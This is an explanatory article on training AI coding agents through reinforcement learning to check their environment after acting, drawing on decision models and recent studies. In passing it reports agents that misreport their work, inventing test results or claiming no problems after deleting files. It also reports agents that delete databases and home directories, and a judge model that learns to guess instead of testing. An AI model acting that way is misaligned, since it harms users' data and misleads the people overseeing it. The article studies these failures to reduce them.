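# Training AI agents to inspect the state of their environment after they act

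## How agents change their environment and how they are trained

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run shell commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a user's own machine, where one request can lead to hundreds of commands. Some of those commands have unwanted effects, such as overwriting a file or leaving a database half converted, and the agent often goes on to the next step without checking the result.

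Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, might teach an agent to habitually check its environment after it acts. Developers could put hazards in the training environments and reward the agent for catching the damage it causes. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained and measured exactly this habit, so the evidence comes from closely related research.

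### One task, command by command

The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's harness. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call, and no step compares that message with the files on disk.

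In an invented example, a project contains `billing.py`, some tests, and `docs/style.md`, a page for new contributors that shows the same Python function twice, first badly formatted and then properly formatted. The user asks the agent to add a discount argument to a function in `billing.py` and to tidy that file's formatting.

| Action | What the agent saw | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `cat billing.py` | the text of the file | nothing changed |
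| edit `billing.py` | "edit applied" | the function has its new argument |
| `pytest -q` | 6 tests passed | the function works |
| `ruff format -q` | no text, exit code 0 | `billing.py` is tidy, and `docs/style.md` is different too |
| final message | none | the user reads that the job is done |

Ruff is a real Python formatter. According to Astral's *The Ruff Formatter*, running the command without a path formats every file in the current directory, including Python code blocks inside Markdown files, and the command exits with code 0 whether or not it changed anything. The formatter has therefore tidied the deliberately bad example on the style page, which now shows the same code twice. This is a silent failure, because the action went wrong but the tool reported success. The agent's final message, that it added the argument and formatted the code, is accurate but doesn't mention the change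 to the style page.

Running `git status` would have exposed the problem, because it would have listed two modified files where the agent meant to change one. It lists only file names, so the agent would need `git diff` to see the changed lines. According to Git's documentation, `git status` covers tracked files that differ from the last recorded version and untracked files that the project does not ignore, so it misses changes to ignored files and to anything outside the repository. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones, and 42% of the damage reports they analysed involved harm outside the project. If the user had already been editing the style page, `git status` would have listed it as modified both before and after the formatter ran, so its output would not have revealed the formatter's change.

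A directory listing would have missed the damage because the file names and locations are unchanged. A long listing also shows sizes and modification times, which helps if the agent notices a recent timestamp on a file it never meant to open. Listings are better at catching deletions, provided the agent knows what was there before.

Rerunning the tests would have missed it too, since no test reads the style page. Tests catch damage only to the behaviour they cover, and only if they run. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave agents projects whose instruction files contained an outdated test command. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through another command, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 such runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agent may also have changed the tests.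 In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20.

### Mutating actions, inspections and habits

A mutating action is a tool call that changes the environment, and a read-only action is one that doesn't. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. A tool without labels is treated as mutating and possibly destructive. The labels are only hints, so a tool marked as read-only could still delete files.

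Labels are little help with the shell, because a single shell tool runs both `cat` and `rm`, so each call has to be judged by its effect. For example, `ruff format` rewrites files, while `ruff format --check` only reports which files it would rewrite. Even `git status` writes a little. As King notes in *git-status.txt*, it refreshes cached file information in Git's index and saves the result. It doesn't change the user's files, so it can count as read-only here. Test runs deserve more suspicion. In one task that Zhong and colleagues built for an experiment, the test command's clean-up step deletes the test data.

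An inspection, or check, is a read-only or test-running call that the agent makes after a mutating action to see the current state of the environment. It differs from rethinking, in which a model might write "let me double-check that" and reread its whole transcript without obtaining any new observation. In the formatting example, the transcript contains only an empty output and an exit code of zero. A careful model might recall that Ruff formats everything when given no path, and suspect a problem, but it would need another tool call to find out what had happened to the style page.

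The check must also be relevant, meaning that its output depends on whether the damage occurred. Running `ruff format --check` after the formatter does inspect the files, but the check passes and is useless here because the damage is that everything is now well formatted.

"Habit" can now have a definition that someone could measure. Training has instilled the habit if it raises the probability that the agent makes a relevant check after a mutating action, without prompting and in ordinary tasks:

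$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{relevant check} \mid \text{mutating action}) > P_{\text{before}}(\text{relevant check} \mid \text{mutating action})$$

It is a probability because an agent doesn't need to run `git status` after every edit. "Without prompting" excludes an agent that checks only because its instructions tell it to. Such instructions are unreliable. Among the 290 reports in the filesystem study, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its context, for instance when the harness compressed a long session. "In ordinary tasks" excludes an agent that has learned to check only in environments it recognises as containing traps.

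### Learning from groups of attempts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. It consists of the prompt, followed by alternating actions and observations until the agent stops. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a commercial coding model was trained, treats the final state of the environment as the result of the rollout. A final-state grader is a program that scores the rollout by examining that state. In many agent tasks the reward comes only at the end, as *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) notes, so a single number scores the whole rollout.

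One number means little without a comparison. The common solution is to run several rollouts of the same task and judge each against the others. With $G$ rollouts, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the agent attempts the billing task four times, and the grader gives each attempt 1 if the function works and no other file has changed, and 0 otherwise.

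| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | formatted everything, ran `git status`, restored the style page | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | formatted everything and stopped | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | formatted everything, reread its transcript and stopped | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | got the function wrong | 0 | −0.25 |

The average is 0.25, so the update makes the actions in A more likely and those in B, C and D less likely. In the version that *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes for agents, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces the call to `git status` in A exactly as much as the careless formatting command that made it necessary. The difference emerges only over many groups, as checks appear more often in high-scoring rollouts than in low-scoring ones. This happens only if the grader's score depends on what the checks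 catch.

Training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the environment inserts the tool's output, which influences the tokens that follow but contributes nothing to the gradient. The agent in rollout A therefore practices asking for the status and acting on the answer, but not predicting the answer.

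If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular variant that *OR Else* (2026) traces to the *DeepSeekMath* paper, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that deviation is about 0.43, so A's advantage grows from 0.75 to about 1.73. Now suppose all four rollouts are correct, but one loses a hundredth of a point for an extra tool call. Division changes its advantage from −0.0075 to about −1.73, so the extra call would be penalized as heavily as catching the damage was rewarded. Cursor left the division out for this reason, having seen that it could massively upweight small differences in behaviour among equally correct rollouts.

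Behaviour that earns no reward can also fade during training. Wang and colleagues trained small models on puzzles and a simulated shop, and prompted them to reason before each move. The models often went back to choosing moves directly when reasoning brought no distinct advantage in reward. The experiment didn't test inspection, but checking is also an optional step that uses tokens, so it could fade for the same reason.

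### How often agents miss the damage

The filesystem study by Zhong and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how agents respond to damage they have caused. The researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Most (205) were issues on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a government database of vulnerabilities. The researchers dropped duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

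Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 a demonstrated attack, and the study bases its impact figures on those 207. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it misreported what had happened, for instance by inventing test results or steps for recovery. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Of the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved files that the user could not fully recover.

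The 68% covers only cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so it doesn't measure how often agents miss their own damage. A user has little reason to report a file that the agent broke and restored a minute later, so the sample probably contains few successful checks. The sample also leaves out damage that neither the agent nor the user noticed, which biases the figure in the other direction. An agent that "carried on" may not have looked, or it may have run a check that missed the problem, as a directory listing would have in the formatting example.

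The figure is also harder to interpret because it combines incidents that caused harm with demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates the two, contrasting a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database with an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers demonstrated without documented harm to any customer. People who design attacks usually want them to go unnoticed, so an agent's silence in those 49 cases is weaker evidence of how it usually behaves.

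More reports of failures would not show how often agents fail, because they don't count the runs without failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety problems, which supports the view that such failures are common but doesn't give their rate. Controlled tests can measure a rate. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks, often while appearing to complete the task. That figure is the worst result, so typical rates are lower. It also doesn't show how often the agents noticed the damage.

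In the filesystem study, Zhong and colleagues built 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden harm, such as a "formatter" that deleted documentation and rewrote source files. Claude Code allowed the harm in 10 of them. The researchers then ran it on a filesystem they had designed, which listed every file change after each command and let the agent undo it. Without being prompted to look for destructive changes, the agent reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the formatter task, it saw the list, investigated with `git diff` and `ls`, and restored the earlier state before reading the script and concluding that it was destructive. In the three tasks where it didn't reverse the damage, it saw the changes but assumed they were intended, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it.

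The experiment covered only eleven tasks on tiny projects with one model, and the agent gained an undo facility as well as the list, so the list may not account for the whole result. Still, the result suggests that the agent mostly lacked information about the effects of its commands, since it usually judged the damage correctly once it saw the list. The filesystem supplied the list automatically after every command, whereas an agent trained to inspect its environment would have to request it.

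## When a check is worth its cost, and who should run it

An agent that has to request a list of its changes uses tokens and time to do so, and usually the list shows nothing wrong. Running `git status` after every command would be wasteful, but never running it leaves damage like the reformatted style page in place. A short calculation shows how often checking is worthwhile, and why training can easily teach an agent to check too often or too rarely.

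### The rule for a single check

Suppose an agent has just made a mutating action. There is a chance $p$ that the action did damage the agent hasn't noticed, and the damage costs $L$ if it stays. Carrying on without looking therefore has an expected loss of $pL$. A check costs $c$ and reveals the damage, if there is any, with probability $d$. The agent then repairs it, which brings the loss down to $R$ (the effort of the repair plus whatever harm remains). With a check, the expected loss is

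$$c + p\,[\,dR + (1-d)L\,]$$

Subtracting this from $pL$ gives the rule. The agent should check when

$$p \times d \times (L - R) > c$$

The left-hand side is the most the agent should spend on the check. The table gives this limit for three invented cases, all with $d = 0.8$ and loss measured in failed tasks.

| Case | $p$ | $L$ | $R$ | Most the check is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary task, scored by a training reward | 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0128 |
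| training environment full of hazards | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.192 |
| deployment, where damage is expensive | 0.02 | 100 | 0.2 | about 1.6 |

In the ordinary task, the check is worth slightly more than a hundredth of the reward for completing a task. The agent therefore gains slightly by checking if the training reward deducts 0.01 for each tool call, but loses if it deducts 0.02. Filling the environment with hazards makes the check worth fifteen times as much, because damage is fifteen times as common.

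Deployment is different because a training reward usually caps the loss. A grader that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure takes away the same point whether the agent reformatted a style page or dropped a customer database, and losing the database could easily harm its owner as much as a hundred failed tasks. The check is then worth about 125 times what the training reward implied. Adding more hazards to training can't close that gap, because even if every action did damage, a check with $L = 1$ would be worth only 0.64. To teach the agent what a check is worth in deployment, the grader would have to subtract more for serious damage, or the training would have to make checks nearly free.

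The rule also doesn't require a check after every action. After ten actions that each carry a 2% risk of damage, the chance that at least one did damage is about 18%, so a single `git status` at that point is worth roughly 0.12 and takes one call. The drawback of waiting is that $R$ rises as the agent builds further work on top of the damage.

### False alarms

A check can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. An agent that sees the style page listed as modified, for example, may mistake the user's own edits for damage, restore the file and destroy the user's work. Let $f$ be the chance of an alarm after a harmless action and $A$ the cost of acting on it. The net value of the check becomes

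$$V = p\,d\,(L-R) - (1-p)\,f\,A - c$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $A = 0.1$, roughly the loss from a few wasted calls, false alarms reduce the value of checking in the ordinary task by 0.0049, from 0.0128 to 0.0079. If the agent throws away the user's edits, so that $A = 1$, the reduction is 0.049, and the agent would do better not to check. Running `git diff` before restoring anything is an easy way to keep $A$ small.

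False alarms create a second problem for training with hazards. With the same check, about 87% of alarms are real at $p = 0.3$, but only about a quarter are at $p = 0.02$. An agent trained at $p = 0.3$ gets little practice at doubting alarms, and may be too quick to "repair" things at $p = 0.02$.

### Irreversible damage and looking before acting

A check loses most of its value if the damage is permanent. If a command deletes an ignored file that has no backup, $R$ is almost as large as $L$. With $L = 100$ and $R = 95$, the check is worth 0.08 instead of 1.6. It still has some value because the agent can stop, tell the user and avoid relying on the missing file. But an agent that inspects a home directory after deleting it, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has done, finds out too late. Permanent loss was common among the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

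By the same formula, checking first is better here. If the agent finds the problem before it acts, $R$ is only the effort of writing a different command, so the check recovers nearly its full value. In the billing example, `ruff format --check` is useless after the formatter has run, but beforehand it would have listed the style page among the files about to change.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for checks of this kind. Its procedure, BlackSwan, holds back every action that would change the environment. The model predicts what the action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and then tests those suspicions with read-only calls. The action runs only if none of them turns out to be true. For example, an agent about to split a dinner bill among the invited guests might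 look for a message from someone who cancelled.

The researchers tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications, and compared it with the same agents acting without checks. These are the results on the harder set of tasks:

| Model | Failed without checks | Failed with BlackSwan | Net share of failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.6% | 15.3% | 63% |
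| MiniMax M2.7 | 47.0% | 26.1% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 72.4% | 18% |

A high $p$ is evidently not enough. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, failed most often, yet checking removed a smaller share of its failures than of any other model's, presumably because it was worse at finding or fixing the problem. On the three models other than GLM, checking let the agents complete 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

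How the agent checks its work also affects $d$. In a comparison with the model's extended reasoning turned off, an agent that listed possible errors in advance completed 81.6% of tasks, while one that listed the conditions its action required completed 76.0%. Both versions completed about 73% when the model formed its list only implicitly, while testing. An agent trained to inspect its work could likewise miss errors by running whichever test it expects to pass.

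Oh and colleagues also report that BlackSwan rejected the action that would have ended the task in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. The difference suggests that the alarms carried information, though these rates aren't clean estimates of $d$ and $f$, since a justified rejection may be the reason that a task succeeded. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of all the actions it examined, which helps to explain the cost.

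Checks before an action can't replace checks after it. Some of the problems BlackSwan flags, such as a possible network failure, can be confirmed or ruled out only by running the action, so the procedure lets the action proceed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checks before the action because later tests are expensive and miss any damage outside the code they cover. The verifier it describes refuses actions that it can't validate against the current files. For example, it would refuse "insert after line 12" because nothing in the instruction would reveal a stale line number. But the verifier doesn't judge whether the intended change is correct, so it would presumably accept `ruff format -q`, which is a valid and unambiguous command.

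### Models in which looking has a price

Statisticians studied this trade-off long before language models existed. In *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, Ross (1968) considered a factory process that may have slipped into a bad state without anyone noticing. In each period the manager can carry on, pay to inspect an item, or pay more to reset the process. In one eight-period example, it is best to inspect when the probability of the bad state is between 0.404 and 0.489, and to reset without inspecting when it is above 0.521. Ross credits Girshick and Rubin (1952) with the first paper on a related model in which an inspection gives only partial information.

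The simple rule compares checking only with doing nothing, so it leaves out Ross's reset option. When damage is nearly certain, the agent can make the repair without checking first. If a formatter always rewrites the style page, for example, the agent should restore that page every time, provided that restoring it is harmless. An environment where the same hazard occurs on every run would therefore teach the agent to apply a fixed repair rather than to inspect.

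In *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, Hansen and Cohen (1993) later added a cost for looking to reinforcement learning. Their process drifts through five states towards a high-cost one, and each look has a cost of 1. From the starting state, a controller that looks at every step has an expected discounted cost of 21.06, compared with 4.98 for one that chooses when to look. Under the best policy, the controller waits 11 steps before looking again when the process is in its safest state, but only 2 when it is next to the high-cost one. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to check rarely while editing a scratch file and often during a database migration.

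The general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, a model of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment and must act on probabilities. Several papers add a penalty for observing. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent chooses an action at every step and decides whether to measure the result, and each measurement reduces its reward. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, analyse the case in which an observation carries a penalty but reveals the full state, with a doctor ordering laboratory tests as their main example. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) analyses mathematically when to observe, including the case where the agent must also learn how its environment behaves.

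Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, give the value of an observation in a form that contains the rule for a single check. Leaving out their discount for future rewards, it is

$$MV = -c + \sum_{s} b(s)\,\big[\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_b)\big]$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the environment is now in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, and $a_b$ is the action the agent would choose without looking. In their example, the best blind choice earns 0.8 on average and an informed choice earns 1, so measuring is worthwhile if $c$ is at most 0.2. For a coding agent whose blind choice is to carry on, only the damaged state adds to the sum. That state has probability $p$, and knowing about it improves the outcome from $-L$ to $-R$, so the net value of checking is $p(L-R) - c$, which is the earlier rule with $d = 1$. Real inspections reveal less than the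 ones in these models. For example, `git status` shows only part of the environment.

Krale and colleagues also found that an earlier learning algorithm, AMRL-Q, always learns never to measure, even in problems where measuring is the best policy. The algorithm updates its estimates for "act and measure" and "act without measuring" with the same reward and the same next state, then subtracts the cost from the first. Measuring therefore always looks worse, because the comparison omits the benefit of a better-informed next action. Scoring whole rollouts avoids this mistake, since the final reward includes whatever the agent did with the information, but the check still needs to affect the grade.

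Language models can also have trouble estimating $p$. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave agents data files whose format was uncertain. An agent could run a small test that revealed one detail, such as the character separating the columns, or it could guess the format and run its code. Each test or run reduced the final reward by a discount factor. Standard reinforcement learning didn't teach the best trade-off, even though the agent trained on file names that held clues to the format. Agents did better when the prompt included probabilities estimated by a separate small model, and training them with those estimates helped further. The tests came before the agent committed to an answer, not after an action that changed its environment, but the result suggests that rewarding an agent for well-chosen checks may produce a fixed routine that ignores how risky each action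 is.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) leaves the decision whether to check only partly to the model. Its method scores each of the agent's beliefs about the environment by how much the task depends on it and how stale or uncertain it is. If the top score passes a threshold and the budget allows, the agent looks up the true value before acting.

### Leaving checks to the harness or a second model

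If an external program can determine when a check is needed, it could also run the check, and agents would not need to be trained to do so. The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built supports this objection, since its automatic list of changes usually led Claude Code to undo the damage without new training.

Another common problem is that a request can time out after the server has carried it out. An agent that tries again may, for example, send a customer two welcome messages. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a check for this in the harness. A wrapper reads the state before retrying and repeats the call only if the intended change is missing. In simulated tasks with a Gemini model, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions, while task success stayed about the same.

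The wrapper's limits are typical of automatic checks. Someone has to write a success condition for each task, because the program can't infer it from the call. A read that returns old data can make a successful action look like a failure. The published algorithm also runs the check only after an ambiguous response, so it would miss a silent failure like the formatter's, where the tool reports success.

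A second model can judge actions without a hand-written condition. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for coding agents. The verifier scores the agent's proposed action before it runs. If the score is low, the harness samples alternatives from the agent and runs the one the verifier ranks highest. To train the verifier, the researchers replayed candidate actions, recorded what happened and had GPT-5.6 grade the actions. In use, the action hasn't run yet, so the verifier has to predict the outcome.

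Their preliminary study used MiniMax-M2.7, which both proposed and judged the actions, on 500 software tasks. It varied which steps received this treatment.

| Steps verified | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| closeout steps, as the agent wraps up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

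The differences in tasks solved are too small to interpret. Each row with verification is a single run, the gap between 76.6% and 76.0% is three tasks, and results without verification varied by a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The cost comparison is more informative. Verifying everything more than doubled the cost with almost no gain in tasks solved, though the 1.29 figure excludes the cost of the model that identified the closeout steps.

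The finished verifier raised the share of tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20% at 1.09 times the cost, while intervening at 3.43% of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions it had not trained on, the share rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. These figures exclude the cost of running the verifier itself. The gains are modest, and they are only in tasks solved, so they don't show whether the agents caused less unintended damage.

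In one variant, the agent was told about the verifier and asked to propose diverse alternatives. Its success rate fell to about 70%, apparently because producing alternatives disrupted its work. Training that puts too much emphasis on checking could have a similar effect.

Zou and colleagues also describe a failure that a check after the action could have caught. In four runs of one task, the agent repaired a parser, regenerated a file that the parser needed and confirmed that the reported examples now worked. In two of those runs, it then restored the old version of the generated file as part of its clean-up and submitted the result without testing again, so the earlier tests did not cover the version it submitted. A verifier could flag the clean-up command before it ran, but it would have to predict that this file mattered. Rerunning the examples after the clean-up would probably have revealed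 the problem without that prediction.

### What training the agent adds

The agent usually has the most information about what an action was for. In the billing example, a harness can report that two files changed, but this is only useful to someone who knows that the agent meant to change one. A second model could work this out from the transcript, but it would have to read it first. An agent in the habit of checking its work would already have the transcript in its context and could choose a check to suit the action, such as `git diff`, a database query or a look at the sent messages. It could also do this in a harness without special checks, and without cautionary prompts, some of which training has already replaced.

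Training may also improve how an agent uses the results of an automatic check. More lists wouldn't have helped Claude Code in the filesystem tasks where it mistook harmful changes for intended ones, but practice at telling the two apart might.

Training makes an agent more likely to check its work but can't guarantee that it will, whereas a wrapper runs the check whenever its condition is met. An agent that misread the user's request is also likely to misread the evidence, and will see its mistake as the intended result. An automatic check is the better choice for predictable checks that take little time or compute, such as confirming that a payment went through before sending it again.

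Training also can't make deleted files recoverable, but a harness that takes snapshots can. Snapshots lower $R$, which makes a check after the action worth running in cases where it would otherwise come too late. With $L = 100$, an undo facility that cuts $R$ from 95 to 0.2 raises the value of the check from 0.08 to about 1.6, provided the agent runs it.

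## What rewards for task success alone teach about checking

The simplest way to train agents to check the results of their actions would be to rely on the rewards developers already give for completing tasks. An agent that catches its own mistakes should complete more tasks. Whether these rewards are enough depends on which mistakes lower the score.

### When a task reward reinforces a check

In the billing example, the grader gave a point only if the function worked and no other file had changed, so only rollout A, which ran `git status` and restored the style page, scored. If the grader just runs the tests, A, B and C score 1 and D scores 0. The average is 0.75, so A, B and C each have an advantage of +0.25, and training reinforces A's call to `git status` as much as B's decision to stop without looking. Rerunning the tests would still help, because D could have found the mistake in the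 function and fixed it before the grader ran. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, make a similar point about debugging: a pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish careful rollouts from careless ones with the same result.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a formula that makes this precise. They analyse an idealized form of training in which the probability of each rollout grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. They apply it to rollouts with and without tool calls, but the algebra works for any behaviour. Let $I$ be the share of rollouts that contain a particular check, $C$ the success rate of those rollouts and $D$ the success rate of the others. The share grows at the rate $I(C-A)$, where $A = IC + (1-I)D$ is the overall success rate. Substituting for $A$ gives

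$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

The check becomes more common only if rollouts that contain it succeed more often than rollouts that don't. It doesn't have to cause the success, so even a useless check can spread if it tends to appear in successful rollouts. The factor $I(1-I)$ also makes rare behaviour spread slowly. With the same gap in success rates, a check that appears in 1% of rollouts spreads about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them.

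The gap may also be tiny. In the previous section's ordinary task, a check was worth 0.0128 of a completed task before subtracting the effort of checking, so $C - D$ would be about 1.3 percentage points. If half of all rollouts succeed, a gap of that size would reach two standard errors only after roughly 12,000 rollouts with the check and 12,000 without it. This assumes the grader penalizes the damage. If the grader ignores it, the gap is zero, and the check can become more common only by chance or because of behaviour that accompanies it.

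Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that roughly fits the formula. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model two tools for answering questions about images, one to zoom in and one to run Python code. They first fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on examples with a different number of tool calls, then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

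| Tool calls in the fine-tuning examples | Effect of tools on accuracy before reinforcement learning | Answers that used tools, before | Answers that used tools, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one | −0.3 points | 68% | 75% |
| two or three | −14.7 points | 59% | 21% |
| four or more | −20.1 points | 51% | 5% |

The models that did worse with tools largely stopped using them. All three models reached 66% to 68% accuracy, so their final scores did not reflect how differently they behaved. However, these tools helped the models find answers rather than inspect the effects of earlier actions.

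For coding agents, the formula suggests that ordinary training should encourage test reruns and other checks on the requested work, but should encourage `git status` only if the grader penalizes unrelated changes. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured and compared the two kinds of check. Many graders don't penalize unrelated changes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the typical grader for software tasks, which applies the agent's patch to the project and runs the task's tests. A patch contains only changes to the project's tracked code, so a deleted home directory wouldn't affect the score.

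### Where checking increased

The clearest case of increased checking involves checks on the requested work. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks. To create each task, agents removed a working feature from an open-source project and wrote tests based on how the original code behaved. The model had to rebuild the feature without seeing the tests, and received a reward of 1 if its version passed and 0 otherwise. It could take up to 500 turns, with no penalty for using them.

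The researchers compared rollouts from early and late in training. They also looked at whether attempts with more of each behaviour passed more often than other attempts at the same task and stage of training.

| Behaviour | Early | Late | Difference in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| files read and searches made before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 | +0.7 points |
| share of new code already drafted in the model's reasoning | 0.36 | 0.63 | +1.95 points |
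| distinct verification commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 | +4.2 points, for checks that the agent wrote itself |

Group-relative training also compares attempts at the same task, so the 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6) is close to a direct estimate of $C - D$ for those checks. The direction agrees with the formula, but the sizes don't. Verification grew by about 25%, while reading grew by 47% even though its difference in pass rate was indistinguishable from zero. The pass-rate differences come from separate validation tasks and partly from different measures, which may explain some of the mismatch. Reading more might also have helped in ways that a comparison of high and low readers can't show.

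Ye and colleagues counted test commands, inline checks, temporary test programs and runs of the program itself as verification. Commands like `git status` aren't among the examples in their definition, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model also looked for unintended changes. The growth carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. The average number of distinct verification commands rose from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to existing software. On ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.99, although the model's score there rose from 4.5 to 21.5.

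Comparisons across tasks can make checking look much more valuable than this. *CUA-SWE* (2026) examined agents that edit software and operate its graphical interface. On web tasks, agents that tried out the interface again after their last edit succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those that didn't. On games, the figures were 16.6% and 12.8%. Better models and easier tasks may explain much of the gap on web tasks. A reward that compares one model's attempts at the same task would not reflect those differences.

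In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model inside three existing coding harnesses with a pass-or-fail reward. The share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repairs, rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. By the formula, such training should also encourage an agent to reread the files it edits, because it can then catch mistakes that would fail the tests, but rereading `billing.py` will not reveal the change to the style page.

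More tool calls don't necessarily mean more useful checks. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training on outcomes alone raised the number of turns with tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 in a small Qwen model, which exceeded the study's estimate of the most calls the tasks could reasonably need. When the reward doesn't penalize extra calls, training puts little pressure on the model to make fewer.

AppWorld should be a better test, because its grader covers more of the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 72 AppWorld tasks. The reward was the fraction of a task's unit tests that passed, and these tests check for unrequested changes as well as requested ones. The share of tasks the model completed on the normal test set rose from 39.2% to 71.3%.

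The agent began looking up documentation 4.7 times per rollout instead of 3.0. It submitted several blocks of code at once about a sixth as often, which let it see one result before writing the next command. Words like "assuming" became about 30 times rarer in its reasoning, and it gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Most of these changes helped the agent gather information before acting or respond to an error it had already seen.

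Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the agent read back records after changing them. In a rollout they summarise, the trained agent looks up the user's roommates, sends them payment reminders and finishes, with no lookup listed afterwards. That proves little on its own, but training might not increase such lookups because they would rarely change the score, even with a grader that examines the database. The researchers point out that AppWorld has no transient failures, so a call that reports success has usually done what it was supposed to do.

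### Where checking disappeared or failed to grow

An agent may stop checking if it can earn most of the reward by guessing. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened during the development of Arbiter, a model that judges programs written for programming contests. Arbiter receives a problem and a candidate program, and can write and run its own tests before deciding whether the program is correct. In a diagnostic run, the researchers based the reward only on whether its verdict was right.

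Over that run, the average number of tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to above 70%. The training reward went up, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The likely cause is that 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have earned 85% of the available reward without running a test.

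The incentive to guess is even stronger when an agent checks for damage it caused itself. If only 2% of actions do unnoticed damage, an agent that always assumes nothing went wrong is right 98% of the time. To discourage guessing, Deng and colleagues gave most of the reward for a rejection only when the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Training raised the verdict accuracy of their model, Arbiter, from 71.4% to 87.4% on their benchmark.

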